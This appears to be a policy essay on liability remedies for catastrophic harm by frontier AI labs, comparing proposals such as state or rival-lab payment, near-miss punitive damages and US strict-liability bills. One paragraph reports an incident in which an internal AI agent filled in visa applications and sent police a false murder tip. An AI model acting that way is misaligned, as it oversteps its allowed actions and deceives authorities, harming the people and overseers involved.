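In *Incorporating Responsibility*, Verstein (2024) proposes that when a company cannot pay its tort victims, the state that incorporated it should pay them. He begins with a well-known New York case in which a taxi injured a pedestrian, John Walkovszky. The owner had divided a fleet of twenty cabs among ten companies with almost no assets, and the court refused to hold him liable merely for doing so. Under Verstein's rule, New York would have had to pay, so it would have had a good reason to make taxi companies carry more insurance.

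States compete for incorporation fees, which bring Delaware about $2 billion a year, and strong protection for shareholders helps attract companies. Verstein wants states to bear the cost of that protection. States could respond by raising fees, requiring insurance or ordering yearly risk audits. International law has a similar rule for space. If a private rocket falls on someone's house, the country that launched it, or allowed the launch from its territory, must pay.

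Verstein argues that his plan would not encourage more risk, because shareholders already escape these losses. He also argues that a state could afford the bill, because $1 billion is only about $1,000 per Delaware resident and most insolvent companies are small. Both points are reasonable for taxis and gas stations, but in the running example, the unpaid $8.5 trillion would come to about $8.3 million per resident.

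A state in that position is judgment-proof too. If Delaware could raise at most $50 billion, its expected loss would be $50 million a year, and it could break even by charging the lab that much. A poorer state would have less to lose and could charge less, so competition might draw the most dangerous labs to the states least able to compensate their victims. Congress could avoid this by incorporating frontier labs itself, but the plan would then be much like Trout's government insurance.

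### Making rival labs pay

Money could also come from the rest of the industry. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier labs pay the damages that the responsible lab could not. Each lab's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing, the size of its models and its AI revenue. American states already do something similar when an insurer fails, by charging the surviving insurers.

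Suppose the lab in the example has four rivals, each also worth $1.5 trillion. The rivals could together lose $6 trillion after the accident. The lab's own shareholders would lose the same $1.5 trillion as before, so they would still refuse the precaution. But the rivals' shareholders would save up to $6 billion a year if the lab bought it, and would gain even if they paid the whole $5 billion cost.

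The plan therefore depends on rivals watching and bargaining with one another. Friedman expects them to agree on audits, share safety tools and perhaps set up a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He would exempt them from antitrust law to remove any doubt that such cooperation is legal. Index funds that own shares in every lab would also have a clearer reason to press for it.

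Friedman considers whether a lab might take more risk if it knew others would pay. His main answer is that rivals would owe nothing until the responsible lab had run out of money, so its shareholders would lose as much as they do now. But he notes that bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work or pass a lab's technology to someone less careful. The government could instead make rivals pay earlier and treat the money as a loan.

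A harder problem is that one lab's disaster could also destroy much of its rivals' value. If governments restricted all advanced models and the rivals lost half their value, the rivals would have $3 trillion left to lose to the victims' claims. They would then pay at most $3 billion a year to avoid those claims, though they would also want to avoid the fall in their own value. Google and Meta could draw on advertising profits, which an AI disaster might not destroy, but an independent lab could not. The formula for dividing the bill could also fail to reward good behavior, because better testing does not reduce a lab's computing or revenue.

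### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts could make a lab pay for catastrophic risk while it still has the money. Gabriel Weil proposes this in a 2024 paper, which he summarizes in *The limits of liability* (2024). If a lab caused a modest accident that could have been a catastrophe, a court would award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's compensation. The amount would reflect the larger disaster the same conduct might have caused.

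Suppose there are 100 near misses for every catastrophe, so that the lab has a 10% chance of a near miss each year. Punitive damages of $85 billion for each near miss would cost it $8.5 billion a year on average, which is the missing amount. A lab with $250 billion in cash could pay such an award. But if near misses were only three times as common as catastrophes, each award would have to be about $2.8 trillion, which is more than the lab is worth. If no near miss came before a catastrophe, the lab would pay nothing in advance. Weil concedes that his method does not work for such risks.

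Trout raises four other objections. The awards would be a major departure from existing law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Near misses related to the worst disasters may be hard to find. Courts would have to guess how closely a near miss was related to a disaster, and their guesses might vary widely between cases. Labs might also decide that hiring better lawyers was a safer investment than improving their safeguards.

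The constitutional objection is serious. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be lawful. If the limit were nine times, a court could award $85 billion in punitive damages only after an accident that had already caused more than $9 billion of harm.

The guesswork is not a reason to prefer Trout's fees, since his experts would have to estimate the same unknown risk without a real accident to study. But fear of a huge award could lead a lab to stop looking for near misses. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that one of its internal AI agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic seems to have found these incidents only recently, while going back through its records.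 A lab facing an $85 billion award might prefer not to do such a review. Ramakrishnan argues more generally that relying only on liability after the fact is partly perverse, because society depends on the labs to discover and understand these dangers.

### Putting a price on limited liability

Simkovic would let companies choose whether to have limited liability and charge those that choose it. He suggests starting at 4% or 5% of the company's revenue or its spending, whichever is larger. Safe companies would tend to give up limited liability to avoid the charge, while dangerous ones would pay to keep it. The government could then raise the charge in industries where most companies kept limited liability, and study those industries more closely.

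Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the third quarter of 2026 imply spending of about $69 billion a year, so the charge would be roughly $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion. If the lab in the example paid $3.5 billion, the charge and its shareholders' expected loss would total $5 billion a year. The shareholders could instead spend $5 billion on the precaution, give up limited liability and owe no charge. At the top of Simkovic's starting range, they would be close to indifferent between the two options. A higher charge in later years could persuade them to take the precaution.

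The scheme works only if giving up limited liability is expensive for a dangerous lab. If the lab's shareholders expected courts to collect just 10% of the unpaid damages, unlimited liability would cost them $0.85 billion a year. The lab would then give up its protection to save $3.5 billion, and the government would mistake it for a safe one. Simkovic acknowledges that companies with unlimited liability would still not bear their full risk. He argues that even a modest charge would be better than providing the protection for free, and that the price could become more accurate with experience.

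There are also very few frontier labs, and Simkovic admits that collusion is easier in a small group. The labs could all give up limited liability for a year to make themselves look safe, then buy it back at a lower price. He expects this to fail because each lab would be tempted to defect, since it would get the full benefit of choosing what suited it best and bear only part of the cost of a higher price later. That argument is more convincing for thousands of restaurants than for five labs whose executives know one another.

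Valaquenta's *Of Equitable Liability* (April 2026) proposed charging shareholders directly. To keep limited liability, a shareholder would have to buy and regularly renew a certificate from a regulated underwriter. The underwriter would cover any harm, *H*, beyond the company's available resources, *A*, or max(*H* − *A*, 0). In the example this is $8.5 trillion, so a fair premium would be $5.67 a year for every $1,000 of shares. The premium would fall if the lab became safer, and others could see from the certificates' market price how dangerous underwriters thought the lab was.

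A shareholder would pay about the same if the lab bought the insurance, and the lab could arrange it more easily than millions of shareholders could. In either case, someone has to be able to pay the $8.5 trillion. Valaquenta would spread the risk through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, and through securities sold to other investors. These would increase the available cover, but probably not to trillions of dollars for one company.

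The certificates could also make a falling share price fall further, a danger Valaquenta includes in the model. If the lab's value dropped to $500 billion, the unpaid harm would rise to $9.5 trillion and the premium to $19 for every $1,000 of shares. Some shareholders would sell, which could lower the price again. If underwriters then refused to renew the certificates, everyone who still held shares would lose their protection just when the unpaid harm had grown.

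### How the remedies compare

The table shows how much the lab's shareholders would save each year by removing the risk. Each figure includes the $1.5 billion they would save under present law.

| Remedy | When the money is due | Saved per year | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present law | After the accident | $1.5 billion | The lab is certain to lose its whole value |
| Minimum assets of $5 trillion | After the accident | $5 billion | Shareholders can raise another $3.5 trillion |
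| Insurance of $500 billion | Every year | $2 billion | The insurer can pay and can judge the lab's safety |
| Government indemnity fee | Before each training run | $10 billion | Experts estimate the risk correctly |
| Payment by the incorporating state | Every year, through its fee | $1.55 billion | The state can raise $50 billion |
| Payment by rival labs | After the accident | $1.5 billion, plus up to $6 billion for rivals' shareholders | The four rivals keep their value |
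| Punitive damages for near misses | After each near miss | $10 billion | Near misses are common and courts know how common |
| Simkovic's charge at 5% | Every year | $5 billion | The lab gives up limited liability once it is safe |
| Valaquenta's certificates | Every year | $10 billion | Underwriters can pay $8.5 trillion |

Remedies that collect money after an accident require someone rich enough to pay, while those that collect it beforehand require someone to estimate the risk. Only the government indemnity fee and punitive damages reach $10 billion without anyone having to hold trillions of dollars in reserve. The fee can do this because it affects the lab's decision even if the government could never pay every victim. It is also more useful than punitive damages against a disaster that might come without warning.

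### Strict liability bills

American lawmakers have mostly proposed making it easier to hold an AI company liable instead. This can increase what the company owes, but it does not usually increase what its shareholders can lose. If shareholders thought there was only a 50% chance that the lab would have to pay, strict liability could raise the value of the precaution to them from $0.75 billion to $1.5 billion a year. It could not raise that value further unless the law also made people other than the company liable.

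The most detailed proposal is a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI. Tsalidis published it on July 24, 2026, as a template for state legislatures (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*), so it has no legal force unless a state adopts it. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis), as the bill is titled, would make frontier developers strictly liable for harms such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them.

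The model bill would exempt passive investors and lenders, and cloud companies that did not shape the AI model. It contains no insurance or minimum asset requirement. But it does include a form of controller liability, because its definition of a developer covers anyone who controls the company through day-to-day authority over how it trains, tests or releases models. A parent company that ran its AI subsidiary this way would be liable. Read literally, the definition could also cover a chief executive who decides on releases.

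A lab would also remain liable for catastrophic harm even if it left risky uses of its model to small companies. The bill would exempt those companies, but victims could still sue them under other laws.

Kahn reports that strict liability was gaining support by October 2026, but warns that it might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. An AI company that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do the work itself.

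### Proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a fault-based rule, rather than strict liability, for hacking by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. They had introduced their AI Agent Accountability Act by October 1, 2026, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The law professor Paul Ohm, a witness at the Senate's hearing on September 30, urged Congress to adopt strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

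Murphy said that executives might go to prison, which could matter more than damages to founders whose wealth is nearly all in the lab.

Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The bill was still a draft when she announced it on October 7. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

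An older Senate bill deals more directly with companies that cannot pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin proposed in 2025, would let people sue both developers and deployers, the businesses that use AI systems. Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* notes that a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent. If the developer was bankrupt, the deployer might have to stay in the case. This could help someone injured by a startup's chatbot, but few deployers could pay much toward a $10 trillion accident.

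In September, Senate leaders were also discussing a duty of care that would require companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Blocking a release does not depend on how much shareholders have to lose, so it could work even for a lab that could never pay for the harm. But President Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules, according to *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (凤凰网科技, 2026). If Congress did override state laws, a state that had adopted the Future of Life Institute's bill might lose it, depending on the wording.

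### Two different bills in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The act requires large developers to report risks and have independent auditors check their safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). An audit requirement doesn't increase what shareholders can lose, but auditors might provide the information that an insurer or a government would need to set a fair price for the risk.

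OpenAI backed a separate Illinois bill that would narrow an AI company's own liability. Such a law protects the company's assets as well as its shareholders' other wealth. If it excused the $1.5 trillion lab from paying for a $10 trillion accident, the victims would lose their claim to the lab's $250 billion in cash. The shareholders could still lose everything if customers left or the government closed the lab, so the exemption might barely change their incentive to prevent the accident. The effect could be larger for a $100 billion accident that the business would survive, because the exemption would remove much of the shareholders' reason to prevent it.
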